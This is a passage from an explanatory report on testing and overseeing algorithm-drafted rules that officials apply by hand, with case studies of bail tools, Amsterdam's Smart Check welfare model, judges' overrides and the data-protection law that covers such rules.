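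Another method, *weighting*, uses only recorded outcomes. Suppose 100 defendants have the same record, and judges released 25 of them, five of whom missed court. Each released defendant stands for four people, so we estimate that 20 of the 100 would have missed court if released. Weighting also requires ignorability, and judges must have released a reasonable number of defendants with that record. If they released only one, his behaviour would decide the estimate for all 100. An outcome model would still produce a believable number, but by extrapolating from people with different records.

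Jung and colleagues tried both methods and a doubly robust combination, like the one in the example of phoning claimants, and got similar results. This agreement makes a technical mistake less likely, but it doesn't test ignorability, which all three methods assume.

Comparing lenient and strict officials relies less on this assumption. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges by rota. A lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants, and a strict one releases 60 of his 100, nine of whom miss court. Analysts know what happened to the lenient judge's 90, so they use the draft rules to pick the 60 with the lowest risk from that group. If only six of those 60 missed court, the draft rules did better than the strict judge with the same number of releases. The two judges must have similar defendants, which the rota should ensure. This method can't test a rule that would release more people than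 the lenient judge did, and it tests the rules only on people she was willing to release.

Jung and colleagues also used the differences between judges to check whether judges had been acting on important facts missing from the records. Some judges' decisions had matched the two-feature rule in nearly 80 per cent of cases, so the estimates for those judges rest mostly on recorded outcomes. Other judges' decisions had matched it less often. If judges had been acting on such facts, the estimates should have shifted with the level of agreement, but the estimated rate of missed court dates stayed at about 12 to 14 per cent.

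*Sensitivity analysis* tests how strong a hidden fact, such as a sympathetic manner, would have to be to overturn the result. For example, if a detained defendant's predicted risk of missing court is 15 per cent, a hidden fact that doubled his odds of doing so would raise the risk to 26 per cent. When Jung and colleagues allowed for a fact that tripled the odds of release and could triple the odds of missing court or cut them to a third, their estimates typically moved by about one percentage point. People who know the courtroom must then judge whether a hidden fact could plausibly be that strong.

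Where random checks are possible, as with housing claims, the agency can avoid most of these estimates.

### What human reviewers notice

People who approve a short draft are supposed to catch mistakes that the tests miss. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model.

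The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some got a model with two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others got one with eight. Within each group, half could see the model's formula and half saw only its predictions. Everybody had the same facts about each flat, and the researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception near the end. A further group worked without a model.

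Participants who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-feature black box did, although they would have done better on ordinary flats by copying the model.

To see whether people would catch a serious mistake, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom and so priced it much too high. Participants who could see a formula corrected the price less than those who could not. In case New York prices had confused people, the researchers divided the prices by ten and repeated the test with 750 new participants. They got the same result.

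The later experiments suggest that participants missed the unusual flats because the formula took up their attention. In one, 1,000 new participants priced every flat before seeing the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In another, a note pointing out the unusual flats almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

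These participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so the experiments don't measure how well a panel of experts can criticise a whole draft. Discussions with experts in the prosecutor's office did lead Jung and colleagues to cut the bail checklist to two features. But a panel that also checks a draft's recommendations on sample files is doing much the same task as the participants. Its members should decide each file before they see the recommendation, and the sample should include some unusual cases. Canada's daily 10 per cent sample would be stronger evidence if officers had decided the files before seeing the recommendations.

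### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model unusually thoroughly, but the results still changed when the city used it on live applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its start in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model would select fewer people for investigation and find errors in a larger share of their applications.

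Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of generalised additive model. It computed a score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged scores above 0.56. Officials received the result from a computer rather than applying rules by hand, but an agency would have to test a hand-applied rule-set in much the same way.

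The city showed its plans to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research on the city, the council objected to treating year of birth as a sign of risk, and the developers removed potentially discriminatory features. The final model left out age, gender and nationality. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the project, arguing that processing every applicant's data was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

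The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts investigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often.

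To correct the model, the developers *reweighted* the training records, so that some counted more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of those 60 files counts as 0.83 and each of the 40 as 1.25, each group has the equivalent of 50 problem files. The developers also reweighted the files without problems, making non-Western ones count more and Western ones less. After this, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

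The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting, which corrected a different gap, widened this one. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

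On its *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register, the city claimed that the model assessed applications better than staff and treated people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations than the old process and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed one. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

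openresearch.amsterdam reports that the city's final evaluation of the pilot found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. Accounts of how the pilot was run conflict. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which contributed to that article, writes in its own account that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse's account is correct, neither finding about performance rests on a direct comparison.

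Investigations probably rose because more than half of the training files were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of the applications that need investigating and 20 per cent of those that don't. If 500 out of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 500, and 80 per cent of the flags are correct. If only 70 need investigating, it flags 242, and 23 per cent are correct. Lighthouse Reports points out that raising the threshold for flagging would have reduced the number of investigations.

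The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A city planning such a pilot should work out in advance how many applications it needs to detect the smallest gap that would make it stop the pilot.

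Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. Members of the team had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its test had found them biased too. It was reasonable not to use the model without better evidence, but the decision left the caseworkers' bias in place. A fairer test would have compared both methods on the same applications and by the same standard.

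### After officials start using the rules

Testing has to continue after approval. In Cursor's interview *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The caseload may also change, which analysts call *drift*.

Some changes show up in the number of document checks. If a large employer moves its staff to irregular shifts, more claimants will have varying wages and the number of checks will rise within weeks. Suppose instead that employers begin sending wage figures directly to the housing agency. Varying wages will no longer lead to mistakes, but claimants will still get two points for them, so the number of checks will stay the same. The agency will notice this change only if it tracks what the checks find.

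A successful rule can also make the features it uses look useless. When an official asks for payslips and corrects the income figure, the agency never makes the overpayment. After a few years, the records will show few overpayments among people with varying wages. An algorithm trained on those records might drop the line about varying wages from the rules, and the overpayments would return. The agency should record the errors that officials prevent as well as the money it has to recover.

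Some of the claims that the rules would pay at once need to be checked at random, since nobody would otherwise look at them. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an advisory report on welfare checks for the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) favour combining random samples with other ways of selecting cases. If testing suggested that 5 per cent of these claims would be wrong, 200 random checks should find about 10 errors. A count between 4 and 16 could easily be due to chance, but 20 errors would be a good reason to re-examine the rules.

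Claimants may also change their behaviour once they know the rules. Someone who learns that a recent move counts against her could leave it off the form. Keeping the rules secret makes this harder, but the secrecy may not last if people compare their results. A better defence is to base the rules on facts that are hard to falsify, as Canada's immigration department recommends to its designers. The housing agency's own record of earlier overpayments is almost impossible to falsify, and the agency could check a claimant's address history against another public register.

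Claimants can adapt to the rules without cheating. If the rules spare people whose employer confirms a fixed salary in a letter, more claimants will send these letters, and the agency will have better information. So for every feature, reviewers should ask whether a claimant who changes it also changes her risk. If her risk stays the same and the agency can't verify the feature, the agency has to choose between keeping that line of the rule-set secret and leaving it out. Secrecy is easier to justify for a line that only triggers a document check than for one that delays payment for months.

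An expiry date forces the agency to look at these results. The rules might lapse after two years unless someone approves them again after checking them against recent claims, with an earlier review if the law or the claim form changes. The agency also has to decide what officials should do if the rules lapse without a replacement, or managers will extend them without a review. A new draft should replace the current rules only if it does clearly better on the same recent claims, because small changes in the records can produce a different draft of about the same quality.

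The agency should keep every version, with its dates, training records, program settings, test results and the reasons for approving it. Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its results when it reran them for Lighthouse Reports, partly because it could not recreate how it had split the records into training and test data. Officials should also note on each claim which version they applied. If the housing agency later finds that giving a point for moving was a mistake, it can identify the people whose payments that point delayed.

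### Striking out a single rule

A reviewer may reject a line because the law forbids it. The other good reasons depend on evidence that the agency can collect:

| Reason to strike out a line | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The agency had looked harder at these people | The pattern disappears among randomly checked claims |
| The line rests on too few cases | Its effect changes greatly when analysts leave out one office or one year |
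| The pattern has faded | The line predicts poorly in the most recent period |
| Officials interpret it differently | They disagree about it when they apply it separately to the same files |
| It burdens one group for little benefit | A draft without it is about as accurate and has a smaller gap between groups |
| Claimants can easily get round it | They can change the fact without changing their risk, and the agency can't verify it |

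A reviewer should not remove a line only because it seems odd, since people have abandoned good formulas for that reason, or keep one only because it sounds sensible, as "moved in the past year" does. El Aazani and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for features selected by an algorithm than for those chosen by experts. A reviewer following this advice would ask the analysts to justify keeping each line rather than wait for someone to prove it harmful.

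Removing a line can change the effect of the others. Under the housing agency's first rule-set, Rosa reached the threshold of three with two points for varying wages and one for moving. If the agency removes the line about moving, she is paid at once, and so is everyone else with varying wages whom the agency has not overpaid before. Those it has overpaid before reach the threshold through the earlier overpayment alone, so the line about wages no longer affects any claim. After removing a feature, the agency should therefore derive the rules again without it and test the result as a new draft.

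## What officials do with the rules

Suppose two officials at the housing agency apply its first rule-set to Rosa's claim. The first counts her wages as varying because they changed every month last year. Adding the point for moving gives a total of three, so the official asks for payslips. The second reads the employer's letter before adding anything up and decides Rosa's wages no longer vary. His total is one, and he pays her. Both would say they followed the rules, and the agency's statistics would show no override in either case.

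An official can change the result by how she records the facts. She can also reject the recommendation, and whether that improves the decision depends on why she rejected it. Most of the evidence comes from American bail hearings, where the judge usually reads a score that someone else has calculated. Studies of officials who add up the points themselves are rare.

### Recording the facts

A mistake in recording harms people only if it affects the decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. The errors affected the sentences that judges imposed in otherwise similar cases, so judges evidently didn't catch all of them.

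Some features leave less room for mistakes than others. The Public Safety Assessment, a points tool derived from past American cases, uses a defendant's age and eight or so facts about criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court clerks looked these up in online records. The interim report on a trial there by the Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, includes definitions and a worksheet for the staff who scored defendants. Two clerks with the same records should nearly always reach the same score, but two benefits officials may disagree about whether a claimant's wages "vary", as Rosa's claim shows.

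An official who dislikes a result can also go back and change an answer. If the second official had first counted Rosa's wages as varying, then changed that answer after seeing a total of three, her claim would not be counted as an override. The change may be reasonable, but the agency could tell whether its officials were correcting mistakes or changing answers to get the result they wanted only if it kept both the first and final answers.

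### How often officials depart from a recommendation

Poland's profiling of unemployed people is the standard example of officials who hardly ever changed the software's result. From 2014, staff at employment offices interviewed each unemployed person and typed in the answers. Software, rather than the staff, then applied the rules and assigned the person to one of three profiles, which determined what help the office could offer. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Researchers who studied the system attributed this to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the software was objective.

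In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic American city where judges receive a printed report on each defendant. The report gives two risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention. Judges rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and over half of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations.

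These rates don't show how much influence the recommendations had. A judge who would have released a defendant anyway agrees with a recommendation to release without being influenced by it. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), which covers 251,917 arraignments in New York City, examines how often judges' decisions matched the city's assessment and whether the five boroughs differed. A high rate in one borough could mean that its judges trust the assessment, or that they had always decided much as it recommends. Distinguishing between these explanations requires withholding the recommendation in some cases.

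### The Dane County trial

The Access to Justice Lab tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County between 2017 and 2019. At each first hearing, a court commissioner, whom most of the research calls a "judge", had to decide whether to release the arrested person on a promise to return, called a *signature bond*, or to require cash bail. Clerks calculated the assessment in every case but printed it for the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge did not calculate the scores, but the printout showed them with a recommendation and the facts behind them.

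She also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which favoured a signature bond.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases from the first part of the trial. From their counts, the judge agreed with the recommendation in these shares of cases:

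| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 70% | 76% |

Most of the agreement would have happened without the printout, which raised it by only about six percentage points. The printout changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, but not how often the judge required it, which was in about a quarter of cases either way.

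These changes did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it imposed bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or spared someone who then missed court or was arrested again. The error rate was about the same in both groups. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly because they would have required bail from many people who didn't need it. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a large language model, which did worse too.

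Imai and colleagues found what they called only suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high scores. A pattern in one subgroup among several could easily be due to chance.

The final results agree with the early ones. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the printout moved decisions moderately towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58 per cent when the commissioner didn't. But 28 per cent of people in the printout group were accused of new crimes, compared with 27 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change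 either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the scores were of little use to the commissioners. The researchers also estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would behave differently if they got bail rather than a signature bond. If the printout changed 6 per cent of decisions, and those changes were spread more or less at random, it would have affected behaviour in about 0.3 per cent of cases, too few for an ordinary trial to detect.

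An agency that tests hand-applied rules in this way would face another difficulty, because officials who know a three-line rule by heart can't set it aside for every other claim. Similarly, a judge who sees the printout in half her cases may start to think along the same lines in the other half, which would hide some of the printout's effect. The housing agency would do better to give the rules to some offices and not to others, although it would then need many offices for a fair comparison. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) raises a related problem. It uses the Dane County records to simulate judges who respond to advice to different degrees, and the measured effect changes with their responsiveness.

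### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Kentucky provides evidence about what happens when officials who already have a score also get a recommendation. The state's tool was a points checklist. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges received the risk level without having to add up the points. From June 2011 a new policy kept the points the same but recommended that judges not set money bail for people at low or moderate risk.

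The recommendation told judges nothing new about a defendant, yet decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 per cent in the low and moderate groups after the change. Albright used high-risk cases, which had no such recommendation, to allow for other trends. The rise suggests that judges were not using the tool only to learn how risky a defendant was.

Part of this rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself led to a rise of 30 to 40 per cent for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a tool that these people were low-risk,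 yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point to the recommendation. The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with judges taking the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, points out that relying on a score can also damage a judge's legitimacy if the score misrepresents a defendant's risk.

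The change in behaviour partly faded. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory. Criminal Legal News reports that more than half of this gain had disappeared by 2016, after changes in the law gave judges more freedom to ignore the tool. Albright's data end in 2013, so they mostly cover the period when judges were most responsive.

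Giving fewer defendants money bail also doesn't necessarily reduce the jail population much, since many defendants can pay. In a report for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, although the tools recommended it less often for a large share of defendants. Some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others. *Roadblock to Reform*, the American Constitution Society's summary of the findings, attributes them to political pressure on judges who have to win or keep their posts. Such a judge may worry more about one notorious release than about many unnecessary detentions, and following a recommendation protects her only if voters accept it as an excuse.

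A line such as "three points or more: ask for payslips" informs officials at the housing agency, but it also gives them a safe choice. Officials who would be blamed for an overpayment may ask for payslips even when a letter in the file answers the question.

### Which overrides help

Angelova and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether overrides improve decisions. They compared each judge's decisions with decisions based on the scores at the same release rate, as in the earlier example of a lenient and a strict judge.

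The city assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from more lenient judges' cases. Without those estimates, the records would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the scores.

The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the scores. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by picking the cases to override at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the scores, so they tended to choose the right people to release despite a bad score or detain despite a good one.

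The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, though far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the scores left out. In a survey, they said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic facts such as race. Judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately, but their decisions showed a similar pattern. For instance, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address.

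The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This did not lower the rate of trouble among the people they released.

An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), found that these judges' overrides widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. This rules out the defence that they were giving up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. The better judges' overrides narrowed the gap.

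RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports similar findings. Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, and the released defendants were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. However, where a judge worked helped predict whether she followed them, so the two groups may have handled different kinds of defendants.

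The Dane County results seem to conflict with these findings, since the judge there did better than the recommendations. This is probably partly because the tool was worse. In the mid-Atlantic city, the scores predicted nearly as well as a sophisticated machine-learning model, whereas in Dane County they barely separated people who would miss court from those who wouldn't. The studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, whereas the Dane County recommendations called for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent, so some of the recommendations' extra errors came from their stricter threshold.

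Some officials can also tell when a score is wrong. The 2022 version cites research by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova on a child abuse hotline where the software had miscalculated some scores. Call workers were more likely to override those scores than correct ones. They had other information about the family, and presumably noticed that the score didn't fit. The same may be true of the St. Louis caseworkers who departed from the usual pattern in favour of households that stood to gain more.

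### One learned tip

In all of these field studies, officials read a result. The closest test of learned advice that people carry out themselves comes from a game. In experiments first reported in 2021, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri had online participants manage a virtual kitchen, assigning tasks such as chopping, cooking and plating to workers with different skills so as to finish the orders quickly. An algorithm compared earlier players' assignments with the best possible strategy and looked for the single rule that would close most of the gap. New players received that rule as a one-line tip.

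People who got the tip did better than those who got no tip or one from a simpler source. They also combined it with their own experience and discovered parts of the best strategy that the tip hadn't mentioned.

This is encouraging for hand-applied rules because it suggests that one well-chosen tip can improve decisions without stopping people from thinking. But the players could see within minutes whether the tip had worked, whereas a benefits official who pays a claim may never find out that the payment was wrong. The players also had a single clear goal and were free to experiment, and their mistakes cost nobody money.

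### Trusting advice too much, too little or selectively

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other evidence suggests it is wrong, or to stop looking for problems it doesn't mention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment in which people monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, people using the aid were more likely to miss the event than people who had no aid. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers who study safety-critical work, warns that bad AI predictions can make experts perform worse.

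*Algorithm aversion* is the reverse. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it had done better than a person. The veterans' hospital that Dawes described may have had this problem. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, while experienced professionals gave it less. Saying that people in general trust or distrust algorithms is therefore not much help in predicting what a particular group of officials will do.

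*Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype one holds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it, and for automation bias, in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert in any of the experiments. That finding has now replicated twice, but it does not rule out that people trusted both sources too much.

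The evidence for selective adherence is weaker. In the second experiment, people more often followed advice that fitted group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had made officials more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but the effect may also be less common than the second experiment suggested.

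Records from Kentucky are consistent with selective adherence outside the laboratory. Criminal Legal News reports a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. They seemed to treat "moderate" as nearly low for white defendants and nearly high for Black ones. This statewide gap doesn't prove that individual judges applied a double standard, because it could also arise if judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendations more than judges elsewhere.

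Researchers' explanations for Poland's low rate of overrides include lack of time and fear of supervisors, although the rate is often cited as an example of automation bias. If time pressure and fear were the main causes, training staff to be more sceptical of software would have changed little.

### Whether human oversight works

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They can't reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones, so their overrides often make decisions worse. He also argued that the policies do harm, because having a person involved makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shifts the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that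 the proposed oversight works, and to get democratic approval for both.

The evidence from judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly supports his first point. Only one in ten improved on the scores, so an agency that cited the right to override as a safeguard would have been wrong about the other nine. But removing that right would also lose the corrections made by the better judges and by the hotline workers, who noticed miscalculations that nobody had told them about. The evidence doesn't support reserving the right for senior staff either, since the better judges had no more experience than the rest.

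Green's argument may apply less to a short rule-set, because the official can see which facts it leaves out. Rosa's official knows that the page has no line about letters. But in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the rules did not help people spot unusual flats. Extra explanation may not help much either. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes sessions with eight sitting judges who saw how a defendant's score would change if some of the facts were different. At first the judges mistook the imagined facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the imagined facts, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Eight judges are too few to settle the question, but their objection is sensible.

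### Designing for better overrides

An agency can make it less tempting for officials to accept a recommendation without reading the file. If a computer calculates the score, the agency can ask the official to record a provisional decision before she sees it, and send the case to a second official if her decision conflicts with the score. This is harder with rules that the official knows by heart. The housing agency could have a clerk add up the points, as Dane County did, while the official reads the file. It would have to pay for two people's time on each claim, so it might do this only for a sample, or for claims where a mistake would be serious.

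Following the rules should also take about as much effort as departing from them. The Home Office's streaming tool required a manager's review only when an official went against the rating, which made agreeing easier. If the housing agency makes officials write a sentence whenever they override the rules, it could also make them write one, naming the documents they read, for a random share of the claims where they don't.

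Recorded reasons are most useful if they identify a fact. "Employer's letter of 3 May confirms a fixed salary" lets a colleague check the decision, whereas "claimant seems reliable" does not. The results in the mid-Atlantic city suggest watching for reasons that repeat something the rules already count, and for groups of overrides soon after a bad case. But officials may learn to write acceptable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, so the agency should compare the reasons with the results.

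Labels also need care. Canada's visa officers see labels that describe how complex a file is, and the housing agency could print "check payslips" instead of "high risk", which officials could interpret differently depending on who the claimant is. The recommendation would still influence officials, as Kentucky's experience shows. An agency that wants officials to weigh the evidence themselves could leave out the recommendation and print the share of past claims with the same score that involved an overpayment, but decisions would probably be less consistent.

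Officials also need to find out how their overrides turned out. If an official overrides a rule to pay and asks for payslips instead, she learns whether she was right when they arrive. If she overrides a rule to ask for payslips and pays instead, she may never find out, so the agency has to check some of those claims afterwards. The agency will need several years of an official's decisions to tell whether she has good judgement. Suppose she pays 30 claims a year against the rules, and 20 per cent of claims with those scores involve an overpayment. If her reasons are worthless, about six of her 30 should be wrong, but chance alone could make it anything from two to ten.

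The agency can learn faster by pooling overrides from every office and grouping them by reason. If officials paid 400 claims because of an employer's letter and only 12 involved an overpayment, the letter is clearly informative. The agency can then add a question about it to the claim form so that the next rule-set can use it. Until then, whether Rosa's claim is paid depends on which official opens her file.

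## How the law treats machine-drafted rules

Most laws on algorithms in government regulate software that handles a person's case, so they often don't cover rules that an algorithm drafted and an official applies by hand. Older principles of public law govern how officials may use policies and when agencies must publish them, and these principles apply however the agency drafted the rules.

### Automated decisions and AI systems

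Four texts are most likely to cover the housing agency's page. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make from personal data. Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the part on automated decisions. Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal government instruction, not a statute. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and sets the heaviest duties for uses it classes as high-risk.

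| Text | What it covers | Official applies the page by hand | Software applies the same rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Almost certainly outside | Inside if the software decides, and possibly if officials nearly always follow it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Probably outside | Inside unless an official is meaningfully involved |
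| Canada's Directive | Technology that assists or replaces officials' judgement | Unclear | Inside, even if an officer makes the final decision |
| EU AI Act | Machine-based systems that infer how to produce their outputs | Probably outside | Probably inside, with doubts about some points checklists |

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

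In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The German court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The CJEU held that the score was a decision under Article 22 because it played a "determining role". Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the logic to her, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

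The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, and no computer evaluates Rosa when an official adds up her points on paper. The algorithm processed the records of 50,000 earlier claimants. The agency needs a lawful basis for using those records, and it must not use them for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. But these duties concern the training data and don't give Rosa the protections of Article 22.

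The judgment matters more if a computer adds up the points. If officials hold the payment in nearly every case where the computer reports a total of three, the total seems to play the same determining role as SCHUFA's score. The judgment doesn't settle whether its reasoning extends to a single agency that both calculates the total and makes the decision. The agency could argue that it doesn't, because the CJEU was closing a gap that arises only when one organisation calculates the score and another decides.

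In Britain, the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. An organisation that makes significant automated decisions must tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health and ethnic origin.

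Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If an official adds up the points by hand without reading the file, a claimant might argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful and that the decision was therefore solely automated. This argument would probably fail, because no automated processing of the claimant's data took place. But ministers can make regulations about which cases count as having meaningful involvement, so the definition could change.

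The ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, has consulted on draft guidance about these terms. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that under the draft, human involvement must be active, not token. The same decision may also be significant for some people but not others. For example, a two-week wait for a housing payment might inconvenience one tenant and put another in arrears. The draft encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everybody unless they can reliably tell who would be significantly affected.

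British intelligence services face a looser test than other public bodies. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the result. If an official could have changed a recommendation but never looked at the file, the decision would not count as entirely automated, though it probably would at another public body.

### Canada's wider definition

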